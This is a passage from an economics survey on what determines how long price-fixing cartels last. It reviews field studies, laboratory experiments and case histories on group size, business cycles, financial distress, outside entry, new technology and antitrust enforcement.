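| American beer | 550–780 | 9 |

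### Members, concentration and coverage

The number of members in a cartel is easy to confuse with concentration and coverage. Concentration is the share of an industry's sales made by its largest firms, usually the top four. Coverage is the share of the market that the cartel's members together control.

A cartel may have many members simply because it needs them to cover a fragmented market. Suppose that in one industry two firms have 40 per cent of the market each and eight have 2.5 per cent each. The top four have 85 per cent, and a cartel of the two largest covers 80 per cent. In another industry, ten firms have 10 per cent each. The top four have only 40 per cent, and a cartel needs eight members to cover 80 per cent.

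Coverage is the best predictor of the three. Dick, Suslow and the economist Jaime Marquez, who reanalysed nearly all of Griffin's international cartels, each found that cartels lasted longer when they controlled more of the market. The result was statistically significant in two of the three studies. The obvious reason is that these cartels have fewer outsiders to undercut them. But firms may also be more willing to join a cartel that they expect to last, in which case high coverage is partly a sign of good prospects.

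This could help explain why member count predicts so little. Recruiting another firm makes the agreement harder to keep, but it also removes an outside competitor, and looking only at the number of members mixes the two effects. Still, this cannot be the whole explanation. Almost all of the 81 international cartels included every major firm in the industry, so they differed little in coverage, and member count had no clear effect among them either.

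The evidence on concentration is weaker. George Hay and Daniel Kelley found that most of the American conspiracies that lasted ten years or more were in highly concentrated markets. Jacquemin and colleagues found that concentration had no significant effect on how long Japanese export cartels lasted, though government support may have mattered more there. Levenstein and Suslow found no significant effect among the international cartels either, but their sample included so few fragmented industries that it cannot show much about the effect of fragmentation. In half of the cartels with data, the top four firms had at least 80 per cent of the market.

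### Four explanations

Economists have offered several reasons why small cartels do not stand out as longer-lived. One is that very small groups can often collude tacitly, without an agreement, and then never appear in the data. The pairs that do form cartels may be the ones that find collusion hard for some other reason, while a cartel of 30 probably gets started only where conditions are unusually good. Comparing the two would then understate how much having more members shortens a cartel's life. This explanation is plausible, but it probably applies less to the modern international cartels. Most of them sold to other businesses at private prices, which makes it hard even for two firms to collude without talking.

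Large cartels also tend to have help, which could hide any harm that size does to their survival. In the modern cartels that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed in 2006, a trade association or a government played a key role whenever there were more than about half a dozen firms. Associations took part in 44 per cent of Posner's cartels. If this help hides the harm, the harm should appear when a study compares cartels that are alike in their use of an association. Levenstein and Suslow's estimates for the 81 cartels hold that use constant, and the ratio for natural death is still slightly below 1. The ratio is imprecise, so this is evidence against the explanation but doesn't refute it.

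A third suggestion is that large groups are easier to catch, which would make them common among convicted cartels. This doesn't explain why they last as long as small ones, because earlier detection would shorten their recorded lives. The estimated ratio of 1.03 for antitrust death is consistent with a modest effect of this kind, and large groups may also expose themselves by relying on associations. But Dick's export associations had no need for secrecy, and the larger ones still lasted longer.

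Collusion may itself increase the number of firms. High prices keep inefficient producers in business and attract new firms, so an industry may have more firms because its cartel lasted. In sugar, the largest firm's share fell from 92 per cent in 1892 to 25 per cent in 1927, a period with several cartels, although many other things also changed. Cartels can also reduce the number of firms. The organic peroxides producers agreed to buy up competitors, with two going to Akzo and one to another member, Laporte. None of the studies of duration measures the net effect.

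### Middling concentration and unequal members

Several studies measure how often cartels form rather than how long they last. Japanese export cartels were about as common in fragmented industries as in concentrated ones. In the industries that Jacquemin and colleagues studied, the top four firms had 59.5 per cent of the market on average, against 62.7 per cent in Japanese manufacturing as a whole. Their share ranged from 10 per cent in cotton textiles to 100 per cent in aluminium ingot.

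George Symeonidis compared 71 British industries that had legal, registered cartels with 80 that were competitive. Cartels became more common as concentration rose to a certain point, then less common beyond it. Since the cartels were legal, the risk of getting caught cannot explain the pattern. Firms in the most concentrated industries may not have needed a formal agreement. Symeonidis suggests another possibility, that firms in such industries tend to be very unequal and that inequality makes collusion harder.

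Under the standard condition for sustaining a cartel, the smallest member's share matters more than the number of members. If three firms hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a market, the smallest gets a tenth of the joint profit and could win all of it for one period by cutting its price. It therefore needs to be as patient as a member of a cartel of ten equal firms, with a discount factor of at least 0.9.

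This assumes that the small firm could supply the whole market. If it can produce only twice its quota, cheating doubles its profit for one period instead of multiplying it by ten. A discount factor of 0.5 is then enough to keep it from cheating, as long as the others can still punish it with a price war. Differences in spare capacity may therefore matter more than differences in size.

A dominant member can help or harm a cartel. It may cut its own output when demand is weak, or punish cheats on behalf of the others, but smaller firms can do little to punish it if it cheats. Firms with different costs also want different prices, which gives them more to negotiate.

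There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. Marquez found that cartels lasted longer when a few members produced most of the cartel's output. The measure is the sum of the members' squared shares. A cartel of four equal members scores 0.25, and one of two equal members scores 0.5, but a cartel of four scores 0.52 if one member has 70 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each. Because a high score can mean either few members or unequal ones, the result does not show which of the two prolonged the cartels, but it makes it less likely that inequality is generally a serious handicap.

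### Experiments that assign group size

In a laboratory, researchers can decide how many firms a market has and whether they may talk, which avoids the problem that real firms choose whether to form a cartel. *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) studied markets of two to five firms, each run by a subject who chose how much to produce and could not communicate with the others. Pairs held back output somewhat. Groups of four or more produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that do not collude, or more. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) lists several later experiments that also found more collusion in smaller groups.

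Those subjects had to collude without an agreement. *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) tested what happens when firms can talk. The experiment put 168 students into markets of two, four, six or eight firms. In each round, every firm named a price from 0 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price sold to all 300 simulated customers. Firms that tied for the lowest price split the sales, and no firm had production costs. In the main experiment, six groups of each size played 29 rounds in silence and then 24 rounds in which members could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices.

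| Firms | Average selling price without talk | With talk | Gain from talk | Chance per round that a price of 99 or 100 falls lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 | 7% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 | 3% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 | 13% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 | 15% |

The last column is a rough calculation from how often prices moved between levels in the rounds with talk. It is the experiment's closest equivalent to a cartel's annual risk of ending. Collusion was clearly less stable in groups of six and eight than in groups of two and four, though groups of four were more stable than pairs. Large groups also recovered less often. Once the price had fallen below 99, pairs got it back to 99 or 100 in the next round 19 per cent of the time, and groups of eight only 5 per cent.

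There were only six groups of each size, so the details are uncertain. Prices decline significantly overall, in the statistical sense, as group size increases, but when firms can talk, only groups of two and eight differ significantly from each other. Some groups of six kept prices high and others did not.

Talk helped groups of four the most, because pairs already did fairly well without it. This gives some support to the idea that very small groups need a cartel less, which would produce a curve like the one Symeonidis found. However, the statistical evidence that the benefit of talking peaks at four is weak. In additional sessions, groups of four talked first and then played in silence. Their average price in the silent rounds was 67, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked, so even a group of four could collude silently once it had agreed on what to do.

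The effect of size also depends on the kind of market. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports a similar experiment in which 180 subjects, in groups of two, four and six, chose quantities instead of prices. When subjects could not talk, pairs colluded perfectly in 23 per cent of rounds and larger groups never did. When they could, perfect collusion occurred in 63 per cent of rounds for pairs, 67 per cent for groups of four and 49 per cent for groups of six, and group size had no significant effect on average output.

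Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how much cheating hurts the other firms. In the price experiment, a firm that undercuts the rest leaves them with nothing for that round. In the quantity experiment, a firm that overproduces lowers the price for everyone, but the others still sell their goods. If they are right, the number of members should matter most where one cheating firm can take most of the customers.

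A meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet (2010) pooled many experiments on communication in social dilemmas, situations where each person gains by not cooperating but everyone loses if nobody cooperates. Talking increased cooperation more in larger groups, though Balliet warned that the data contained too few large groups for a thorough test. The result also doesn't show that large groups cooperate better than small ones, since the large groups may have had more room to improve.

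### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

Firms form a cartel only if they expect an agreement to be worth the trouble, a choice that laboratory groups do not have. Real cartels with many members are therefore likely to have some other advantage. They can also set up committees or use a trade association, while the students had only a minute of chat. Size should matter less in the laboratory in one respect, because everyone saw every price after each round and nobody could give a secret discount. Size still mattered in the price experiment, which suggests that its effect is real and that other differences between cartels hide it in the field.

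The two kinds of study also measure different things. Field studies usually date a cartel's end to when its members give up. None of the eight-firm groups that kept talking had ended by that standard, even though their average price was only 55 out of 100. The American beer cartel of the 1930s had at least 550 members and lasted nine years, but Levenstein and Suslow report price wars in every year of the study. A large membership may therefore weaken a cartel's control over prices more than it shortens the cartel's recorded life.

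## Do demand shocks, fast growth or financial distress end cartels?

A change in the economy can weaken a cartel by raising what a member gains from cheating today or lowering what it will earn from the agreement later. A member in financial trouble may also stop caring about later profits. Economists agree that impatience endangers cartels, but they disagree about whether slumps or booms endanger them more.

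### Slumps or booms?

The traditional view is that price wars break out in recessions, when firms are desperate to keep up revenue. Green and Porter's model partly supports this view, since its price wars follow unexpected falls in demand that members cannot tell apart from cheating. Rotemberg and Saloner argued in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986) that when firms can see demand changing, the danger is greatest in a boom. A firm that undercuts its rivals during a boom captures an unusually large market, but its later punishment depends only on average future demand.

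Suppose four equal firms face an interest rate of 30 per cent per period, just under the limit of 33 per cent for four firms. At the price that maximises their joint profit, they earn €80 million between them in a slack period and €120 million in a boom. Each period is equally likely to be slack or a boom, whatever happened before.

- A firm that cheats takes the whole profit instead of a quarter of it. It gains €60 million in a slack period and €90 million in a boom.
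- After it cheats, the cartel collapses and the firm loses its future share, which averages €25 million per period. At 30 per cent interest, that is worth about €83 million today.
- The threat of collapse therefore deters cheating in slack periods but not in booms.
- The firms can solve this by cutting their price in booms until the joint profit is only €100 million. The gain from cheating falls to €75 million. The average future share falls to €22.5 million, which is worth €75 million today, just enough to deter cheating.

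The result depends on booms being unpredictable, but good years tend to follow good years. John Haltiwanger and Harrington showed that this can reverse the prediction, because a member who cheats during a boom would lose the high profits expected to follow. The cartel is most at risk when members expect demand to fall, since they have less future profit to protect.

These theories are mainly about prices, so data on how long cartels last test them only indirectly. In Rotemberg and Saloner's main model, the cartel lowers its price in a boom but never ends. An earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), also considers firms that can charge only the monopoly price or the competitive one. Those firms stop colluding altogether when demand is high enough.

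As evidence, Rotemberg and Saloner pointed to price wars among railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, both in periods of high demand. They also found that cement prices tended to fall when the economy was doing well, although cement was a standard example of an industry whose cartels broke up in recessions. A broader study of American manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in either recessions or booms. But prices moved against the business cycle more in industries with high profit margins, as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted.

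### What happened to older, legal cartels

Dick used export prices to separate the swings that American exporters could have anticipated from those they could not. Export cartels failed more often in anticipated downturns, while unanticipated changes had no significant effect. This best fits Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, in which members have less reason to cooperate when they expect bad times. Green and Porter's model would instead suggest more failures after unexpected falls in demand, and if booms ended cartels, failures would be more common in good times.

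Dick also found that longer-lived cartels operated in periods of stable prices. The measure of stability was rough because it used price indices for only four broad product groups. But the link appeared even though prices usually drift more over longer periods, which should have made them look less stable for longer-lived cartels.

Suslow used data on industrial production and the dates of American business cycles to study cartel contracts between the world wars. Contracts ended sooner when the economy was volatile, whether it was growing or shrinking. One explanation is that any large change makes the agreed prices and shares outdated. Members then have to renegotiate, and they may fail to agree even if nobody has cheated.

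A British government survey from the 1940s also found that cartels tended to be unstable in industries exposed to violent changes in economic conditions. Cartels in matches, electric lamps and quinine, where conditions were steadier, operated for long periods.

German cartels before the First World War seem to have coped better with slumps. Steven Webb found that downturns did not make these cartels less stable, and argued that the cartels protected themselves by selling surplus output abroad for less than at home. Booms caused more trouble, because the more successful firms grew tired of the cartel's restrictions and tried to escape them. This resembles Rotemberg and Saloner's argument, but in their model firms undercut for a quick gain, whereas these firms seem to have wanted room to grow.

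Few of the 19 industries in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies show a clear link with the business cycle. Only one cartel, in international steel, reportedly collapsed because of a visible fall in demand. Many others formed when prices were falling, but usually because of new competitors or the merging of separate markets rather than weak demand. The case studies could miss some effects of a slump, since a historian who records a quarrel over quotas or a case of cheating may not mention that falling demand provoked it.

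A laboratory experiment by Robert Feinberg and Christopher Snyder supports the distinction between visible and hidden shocks. Subjects kept colluding through downturns they could observe, but hidden falls in demand undermined collusion. Real recessions are easy to see, so they may threaten a cartel less than an unexplained loss of orders in its own industry. Dick's finding remains an exception.

### Fast growth

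Steady growth should help a cartel, because it makes future profits larger relative to today's. If profits grow at rate g per period, the standard condition becomes δ(1 + g) ≥ 1 − 1/n. Ten equal firms can keep their agreement at an interest rate of up to about 14 per cent per period if profits grow by 3 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent without growth.

The evidence on growth is mixed. Jacquemin and colleagues found that Japanese export cartels did not last as long when demand grew faster. Dick found that the longer-lived American export cartels operated in periods of growing demand.

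Marquez's reanalysis of Griffin's international cartels is weak evidence that growth shortens cartels' lives, though it is sometimes counted as a second study showing this. In their study of 81 modern cartels, Levenstein and Suslow wrote that Marquez found rapid growth increased instability, but their 2006 survey describes the effect as not statistically significant. The summary of an earlier version, *Life Expectancy of International Cartels* (Marquez, 1992), does not mention growth.

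Moderate growth may be best for collusion. Symeonidis found that British cartels were more common in industries growing at a moderate rate than in those growing or declining rapidly. He argues that growth makes firms value the future more, but very rapid growth creates uncertainty and attracts newcomers. This could reconcile Dick's result with that of Jacquemin and colleagues if the Japanese industries were growing much faster, although nobody has tested this directly. The British figures also show where cartels existed, not how long they lasted.

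### Modern cartels and the business cycle

Levenstein and Suslow tested several measures of economic conditions on their 81 international cartels. The table gives hazard ratios for natural death, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the published test statistics. The estimates cover the 73 cartels with accounts available for at least one member, including 29 cartels that died naturally.

| Condition during the year | Hazard ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
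|---|---|---|
| American recession | 2.23 | 0.8–6.4 |
| World economic growth one percentage point higher | 1.14 | 0.6–2.0 |
| Dollar index one point further from last year's level | 0.96 | 0.8–1.15 |
| Treasury bill rate one percentage point higher | 0.96 | 0.7–1.3 |
| A member unable to cover its interest payments | 3.41 | 1.2–9.9 |

Only the last effect is statistically significant, but the intervals for the others are wide, so the data do not show that economic conditions are harmless to cartels. A recession could plausibly leave the risk of natural death about the same or multiply it several times.

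Levenstein and Suslow found no effect from exchange rates, although currency movements may make an agreed price favour one member over another when members sell in different currencies. Some cartels planned for this, which may explain the result. The specialty graphite cartel allowed for currency changes in its agreement, and once decided on an emergency price increase of 5 to 10 per cent in certain countries. Levenstein and Suslow's measure is also crude, because it tracks the dollar against an average of other currencies, while a given cartel might depend on the rate between the yen and the Deutschmark.

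Levenstein and Suslow also compare world output with a smooth long-run trend, but they report the result inconsistently. They mark it as significant at the 5 per cent level in their table, but write in the text that no business-cycle measure is. The test statistic is 1.94, just below the usual threshold of 1.96, and in their later American study they call the result "marginally significant". The sign suggests that cartels were more likely to end when output was above its trend, which would support Rotemberg and Saloner.

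The size of this effect is also unclear, because the published hazard ratio of 1.00 is rounded and applies to a gap of only one billion dollars between world output and its trend. The typical gap was about $156 billion, and at that distance a ratio of 1.002, which would also round to 1.00, would mean a 37 per cent higher risk. The result is at most a hint, because it comes from one of four business-cycle measures and the recession estimate points in the opposite direction. If none of the four mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be nearly a one in five chance that at least one would reach the 5 per cent level.

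Levenstein and Suslow's study of 247 American price-fixing cartels, which has far more endings and covers several recessions, also found no link between the business cycle and break-ups. Its estimates imply that when American output was 1.5 per cent above trend, a typical deviation, a cartel's annual risk of ending was between about 16 per cent lower and 10 per cent higher than at trend. This is much stronger evidence that ordinary business cycles have little effect. But investigators ended many of these cartels, so the study may understate any effect on those that collapsed on their own.

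Abrantes-Metz, Connor and Metz report in *The Determinants of Cartel Duration* that the state of the economy can affect how long a cartel lasts. But their results were sensitive to unobserved differences between cartels and left much of the variation in duration unexplained.

### Were the older shocks simply larger?

Levenstein and Suslow attribute the contrast with earlier research to the size of the shocks. In the older studies, the Great Depression and the Second World War outweighed every other economic influence. The modern international cartels faced no comparable shock. World output grew every year of the sample period, by 0.4 to 6.2 per cent.

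A cartel might be able to adjust its prices and quotas in an ordinary recession but not when its market shrinks by half. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that German cartels survived the milder downturns before 1914. The American study includes larger swings than the international one, but none close to those of the 1930s.

The older and newer studies also differ in ways other than the size of the shocks. Suslow used industrial production, which is closer to what most cartel members sold than world output is. A chemical company's orders can collapse while the world economy grows. Many of the older cartels were also legal, so investigations unrelated to demand ended far fewer of them. The modern results are good evidence that cartels can survive ordinary recessions, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a severe shock to a single industry.

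### When a member runs out of money

A member close to bankruptcy has little reason to value profits several years away or fear a future price war, because it may have closed by then. Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes pointed out that its healthier rivals may also stop cooperating, because they may prefer to cut prices and hasten the exit of a firm they can no longer rely on.

Levenstein and Suslow measured financial distress by dividing each member's available earnings by the interest it owed that year. They used the weakest member's ratio, because one impatient firm is enough to break an agreement. When that ratio was below one, meaning the member could not cover its interest payments, the cartel's annual risk of natural death was about 3.4 times as high, or roughly 18 per cent instead of 5.

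This estimate rests on very few cases. A member was in such financial trouble in only about 4 per cent of cartel-years, or roughly 20, and the published figures imply that about four natural deaths occurred in them. A failing cartel could also cause the trouble by reducing its members' earnings, though this is less likely for large, diversified companies, whose finances may depend little on one cartelised product. Many natural deaths were also leniency applications, and a firm short of cash has a strong reason to avoid a fine, whether or not it still wants to be in the cartel.

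Meghan Busse linked airlines' financial condition to price wars, which gives some support to the idea that financial distress ends cartels. In the American cartel study, neither measure of financial weakness had a significant effect, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the figures did not come from the cartel members themselves.

### Why interest rates matter in one study but not the other

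Higher market interest rates should also make firms less patient, but they had no visible effect on the international cartels. This may be partly because changes in interest rates affect firms' patience much less than impending bankruptcy does.

In a cartel of four equal firms, each needs a discount factor of at least 0.75 to keep colluding. If the interest rate rises from 3 to 8 per cent per period, the discount factor falls only from 0.97 to 0.93, so an ordinary change in market rates would affect only a cartel already near its limit. But if one member has a 30 per cent chance of closing before the next period, its effective discount factor at 3 per cent interest is 0.7/1.03, or 0.68, and it will cheat.

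Among the 247 American cartels, however, each additional percentage point in the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) went with an 8 per cent higher annual risk of ending (95 per cent interval: 1 to 15 per cent). A four-point rise would increase an average cartel's annual risk by about 36 per cent, from roughly 18 to 24 per cent.

The two results are compatible. The interval for the international cartels, from 0.7 to 1.3 per percentage point, includes the American estimate of 1.08. The international study had only 29 natural deaths, too few to detect an effect of that size. The two studies also used different interest rates. The international study used the three-month Treasury bill rate, which rises with inflation even when borrowing is no more expensive in real terms. The American study used the ten-year government bond rate minus the previous year's inflation.

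Levenstein and Suslow suggest that interest rates varied more over the longer American period. But rates had a standard deviation of about two percentage points in both samples, so the larger number of endings and the better measure of borrowing costs seem more important. Levenstein and Suslow also suggest that the market rate may be a proxy for financial pressure on individual members. High real interest rates may have pushed some of the small firms in the American sample into the kind of financial trouble that ended international cartels.

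The American result could also be partly a coincidence of timing. All cartels face the same interest rate in a given year, so the 1,392 cartel-years contain only about half a century of independent variation in rates. Real rates peaked in the mid-1980s, and American authorities broke up many local cartels in the 1970s and 1980s. If prosecutors were most active when borrowing was expensive, high interest rates would appear to end cartels even if they had no effect on members' patience. The mid-1970s are also an exception to the pattern, because break-ups surged while real rates were negative.

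## How often do outsiders and new technology undo a cartel?

Outside competition ended many of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies, and cartels cause some of it themselves. An outsider can sell at the cartel's high price without limiting its own output. A more effective agreement makes it more profitable for outsiders to build or expand plants, and they have more time to do so the longer it lasts.

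Members often put up with outsiders at first because cutting the price to keep them out would reduce profits more. In an invented example, a cartel makes a product for €60 a tonne and sells 100 tonnes a year at €100, for a profit of €4,000. Outsiders need a price of €80 to make entry worthwhile. The cartel could keep them out by charging just under €80, but even if it then sold 110 tonnes, it would earn only about €2,200. If it instead holds the price at €100 and cuts its own output to make room, it earns more than €2,200 until outsiders are selling 45 tonnes. By then the outsiders have built their plants and may keep selling at any price that covers their running costs, so a price cut may come too late to remove them.

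The prospect of entry can also break a cartel before any outsider arrives, by making cheating more tempting. If e is the yearly chance that newcomers wipe out the members' profit, the standard condition for n equal firms with discount factor δ to keep their agreement becomes δ(1 − e) ≥ 1 − 1/n. If the interest rate is 3 per cent and members take a year to respond to cheating, four firms can keep their agreement as long as e is below about 23 per cent, but ten can do so only if it is below about 7 per cent. A researcher would probably attribute the resulting collapse to cheating.

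### Vitamin B6

Outsiders overwhelmed the vitamin B6 cartel, according to a European Commission decision (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2003). In 1989 the Swiss company Roche had about 40 per cent of the world market, the Japanese companies Daiichi and Takeda had 12 and 11 per cent, and Chinese producers had 3 per cent. The price fell by 15 to 20 per cent during 1989 and 1990. In January 1991 Roche's executives went to Tokyo, where the three companies agreed to divide only the "available" market, meaning what remained after Chinese sales, in line with their 1990 sales.

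The price in Europe rose from 51 German marks a kilogram in early 1991 to almost 80 a year later. The cartel had some luck, because two other producers, BASF and Merck, had left the market and Daiichi had closed an old plant before its new one was ready. In April 1992 Roche and Takeda concluded from the shortage that they could keep raising the price, and they set a minimum price of 90 marks from July.

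According to Roche, the Chinese share reached about 48 per cent in 1993. (Levenstein and Suslow date the starting figure of 3 per cent to 1991, but the Commission gives it for 1989.) As the Chinese share rose from 3 to 48 per cent, the share of world sales held by a member with a fifth of the remaining market would have fallen from 19 to 10 per cent.

The members argued over how to respond. In May 1993 Roche wanted to reduce sales to fit the smaller market, while Takeda thought prices would hold even if volumes grew. Daiichi skipped joint meetings and undercut the others. Roche and Takeda decided to match Daiichi's prices but not those of the Chinese suppliers, who were reportedly selling below cost. The price fell sharply from the middle of the year. In February 1994 Roche and Takeda agreed to watch the market for another six months, but by June the members had given up. In July Roche cut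 its price by 28 per cent to match the Chinese suppliers.

A researcher could also attribute this ending to disagreement, or to cheating by Daiichi, but losing half the market made both much harder to control. It is less clear how much the cartel attracted Chinese suppliers, since the shortage would have raised prices anyway. Their share had fallen back to 16 per cent by 1997, after the price collapsed, which suggests that many had entered because the price was high.

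Chinese exports disrupted two other vitamin cartels at about the same time. The folic acid producers had planned to sell about 111 tonnes in Europe in 1993 but sold about 80. Takeda says it told Roche in June 1994 that their agreement was no longer in effect. The vitamin C producers cut their 1993 quotas by about 2.5 per cent to support the price, which left more room for the Chinese. Takeda later proposed that the members buy up Chinese vitamin C in proportion to their shares. The plan failed because it might have reopened negotiation of the shares they had fixed in 1990, which Roche refused to discuss.

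The vitamin C cartel was still setting prices in August 1995. By then its members were also worried about an American criminal investigation, so Chinese producers may not have been the only reason it ended. The European producers did not win the market back, and the European Union now imports all its vitamin C, according to the European feed manufacturers' federation (FEFAC, 2025).

### Does the threat grow with a cartel's age?

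Dick's data on American export cartels fit the idea that outsiders and new technology become a greater threat as a cartel ages. In figures quoted by Levenstein and Suslow, a cartel in its tenth year was 28 to 48 per cent more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. But these figures cover endings of every kind, and other problems may also grow with age.

The modern cartels don't support the idea that the risk of entry rises with age faster than other risks do. If it did, cartels ended by outside producers should have been older than average, but the seven that Levenstein and Suslow classed this way had lasted an average of 6.4 years, compared with 8.1 for the whole sample. Seven cases are too few to settle the matter, and three of them were the cartels in vitamins B1, B2 and B6. All three faced growing Chinese exports, so the timing probably had more to do with Chinese industry than with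 their age.

### Markets that are easy to enter

Nineteenth-century American salt producers formed the first known price-fixing cartel in the United States. They repeatedly tried, by legal and other means, to fix prices, limit output and reserve territories. Some state regulators helped them, but each arrangement collapsed within two years. Levenstein studied these attempts and concluded that the barriers to entry (whatever makes it slow or expensive for a newcomer to start producing) were too low for any agreement to last. Karen Clay and Werner Troesken reached a similar conclusion about late nineteenth-century whiskey distillers, who could not raise their price without losing market share.

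Firms seem less inclined to form cartels in markets that new firms can enter easily. Levenstein and Suslow report that American export associations tended to form in industries where entry was slow. Symeonidis found that British cartels were more common in industries that needed a lot of capital, which usually makes entry harder. Most recorded cartels therefore had some natural protection, and without it, entry would undo an agreement faster than their histories suggest.

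### Taking newcomers in or keeping them out

A cartel's most peaceful response to a newcomer is to admit it. Cartels in bromine, diamonds and potash all did this without disrupting their prices. But existing members have to give up some sales, so each one's profit falls even if the price holds.

Of the 81 modern cartels, 36 per cent acted to keep outsiders out. Some bought the outsiders, as the organic peroxides producers agreed to do. American prosecutors accused the graphite electrode producers of agreeing to restrict outsiders' access to manufacturing technology, and the makers of steel beams faced a similar accusation. After German reunification, an East German company began competing with the electrical carbon cartel abroad. The members refused to sell it any graphite and systematically offered all its customers lower prices. Such campaigns are risky when cartels are illegal, because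 the victim can complain to the authorities, as Powerpipe did.

Other cartels turned to governments for protection. Potash producers sought export tariffs, and citric acid producers sought antidumping duties, which governments impose on imports they consider unfairly cheap. Salt producers sought state regulation, but it did not save them.

### Forty-seven attempts to enter shipping

The most detailed evidence on cartels fighting newcomers comes from British shipping between 1879 and 1929. *Entry and Predation* (Scott Morton, 1996) covers three cartels, known as conferences, that controlled scheduled cargo services from Britain to South Africa, India and the Far East. They were legal and set freight rates and sailing schedules openly.

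The shipping conferences charged enough to make entry attractive. When a shipowner named Houston entered the South African trade and set off a price war, half the usual rates still covered his costs. The conferences used deferred rebates to keep customers from switching to newcomers. A merchant who shipped only with conference lines for six months earned a refund, usually 10 per cent of the freight bill. The lines paid it only if the merchant stayed loyal for another six to nine months, so anyone who switched lost about 10 per cent of a year's freight costs.

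Scott Morton found 47 cases in which a shipping line nevertheless entered one of these routes. She classed an entry as causing a price war if rates fell by more than 20 per cent. In a typical war, rates fell by half and stayed low for three months, although some wars lasted only two days and others a year.

| Conference's response | Entries | Entrant left | Entrant stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price war | 14 | 6 | 8 |
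| No price war | 33 | 4 | 29 |
| Total | 47 | 10 | 37 |

Nearly four-fifths of the entrants stayed, including more than half of those the conferences fought. The four that left without a war did so under agreements in which each side withdrew from the other's territory. When a conference admitted an entrant after a war, rates returned to exactly their prewar level. These entrants reduced the existing members' share of the trade but did not end the agreement.

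Conferences were about 36 per cent more likely to fight a price war against a line less than five years old than against an older one, and they were less likely to fight large lines than small ones. This fits economists' long-purse theory, in which a cartel fights rivals that it expects to run out of money first. Wars were also rarer when trade was growing, because a conference could then give a newcomer some sailings without taking them from existing members. The time since the last war made no clear difference to the chance of a new one, which does not support the idea that conferences fought regularly to maintain a fearsome reputation.

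These price cuts went beyond ordinary competition. In letters quoted by Scott Morton, members of one conference discussed "punishing Strick by making him take unremunerative rates". The letters also show that the fight was hard to coordinate because its cost fell unevenly on members. Conferences often evened out the cost through payments between members.

A later study, *Social Status, Entry and Predation* (Podolny and Scott Morton, 1999), found that the conferences were 40 per cent less likely to fight entrants whose owners had high social status. Members may have expected such owners to keep their word once admitted. High status could also have been a sign of family money, which would fit the long-purse theory.

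The six departures in 14 wars probably overstate how well price wars work in general, because the conferences mostly fought weak entrants. But the figures also leave out any lines that were deterred from entering by the threat of a war.

Scott Morton also chose three conferences that remained stable throughout the period, so the study cannot show how often entry destroys a shipping cartel. The conference serving Singapore was very unstable because many ships without a fixed schedule passed through the port with empty space on their way back to Europe and competed for cargo. Such ships were scarcer in South Africa. Conferences using the same kind of agreement thus had much more trouble where outsiders could easily take their cargo.

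### Did exclusion help the modern cartels?

Levenstein and Suslow write in their 2010 working paper that cartels which acted against outsiders were "somewhat less likely to break up", but their tables show the opposite. In all ten versions of their model, such cartels had a higher risk of natural death, with hazard ratios from 1.81 to 2.98. Only the highest ratio is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. In the basic version the ratio is 2.24, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.8 to 6, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to a much higher one.

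Even a ratio well above one would not show that exclusion backfires because, as Levenstein and Suslow point out, cartels act against outsiders only when they face a threat. Suppose a cartel that faces no threat from outsiders has a 4 per cent annual risk of ending, while a threatened cartel has a 12 per cent risk if it does nothing and an 8 per cent risk if it fights back. If every threatened cartel fights back, these cartels will end twice as often as unthreatened ones, even though fighting back cut their risk by a third.

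The ratio also covers natural deaths of every kind, and outsiders were the main cause of only seven. To find out whether exclusion works, researchers would need to compare cartels that faced similar threats but responded differently. Scott Morton's data come closer to allowing this, but the conferences fought the entrants they expected to beat, so that comparison is not fair either.

### New technology

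Technical change can undo a cartel by lowering outsiders' costs or by giving customers a substitute for its product. For instance, Monsanto competed with the methionine cartel by selling a new liquid form of the additive.

Levenstein and Suslow report that technical change was decisive in ending four (7 per cent) of the 54 cartels in Griffin's sample, those in rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate. Their table gives 9.3 per cent, which would be five cartels. Either figure may be too low, because new technology often arrives through new entrants or substitute products, which Griffin counted separately. A newcomer with a better process, for example, could easily count as entry.

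In the case studies, new technology disrupted cartels in bromine and among the railroads that carried oil, but technical change in the Canadian oil industry did not disrupt collusion there.

Jonathan Baker argued in 1995 that cartels make themselves vulnerable to outsiders with new technology, because established firms in a cartelised industry are less likely than newcomers to adopt innovations. Outsiders can then enter to take advantage of both the high price and the profitable ideas that members have neglected.

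Symeonidis found that after a 1956 law led most British cartels to abandon their agreements, the number of innovations in research-intensive industries did not change. This is some evidence against the view that cartels make a whole industry less inventive. It does not refute Baker, whose argument is about whether cartel members or newcomers put innovations to use.

Symeonidis also found that collusion was less common in industries that spent heavily on research and advertising. If firms seldom form cartels where technology changes quickly, most of the agreements in these samples were in industries where it was fairly stable. The few endings that Griffin attributed to technical change would then be a poor guide to how long an agreement could last in a fast-changing industry.

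## How much do antitrust enforcement and leniency shorten cartels?

Among Levenstein and Suslow's 81 modern cartels, the authorities ended 49 without a member's confession, an annual risk of about 7.5 per cent. If leniency applications also count as discovery, the annual risk of collapse estimated earlier ranges from 2.3 per cent, if the authorities later uncovered every collapsed cartel, to 8.6 per cent, if they uncovered only one in ten. If every cartel faced the same constant risks, the average cartel would have lasted 12 to 43 years without discovery instead of eight, so discovery would have shortened its life by 30 to 80 per cent.

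Researchers have tried to pin down the effect by comparing cartels before and after enforcement became tougher in the 1990s.

### What changed in the 1990s

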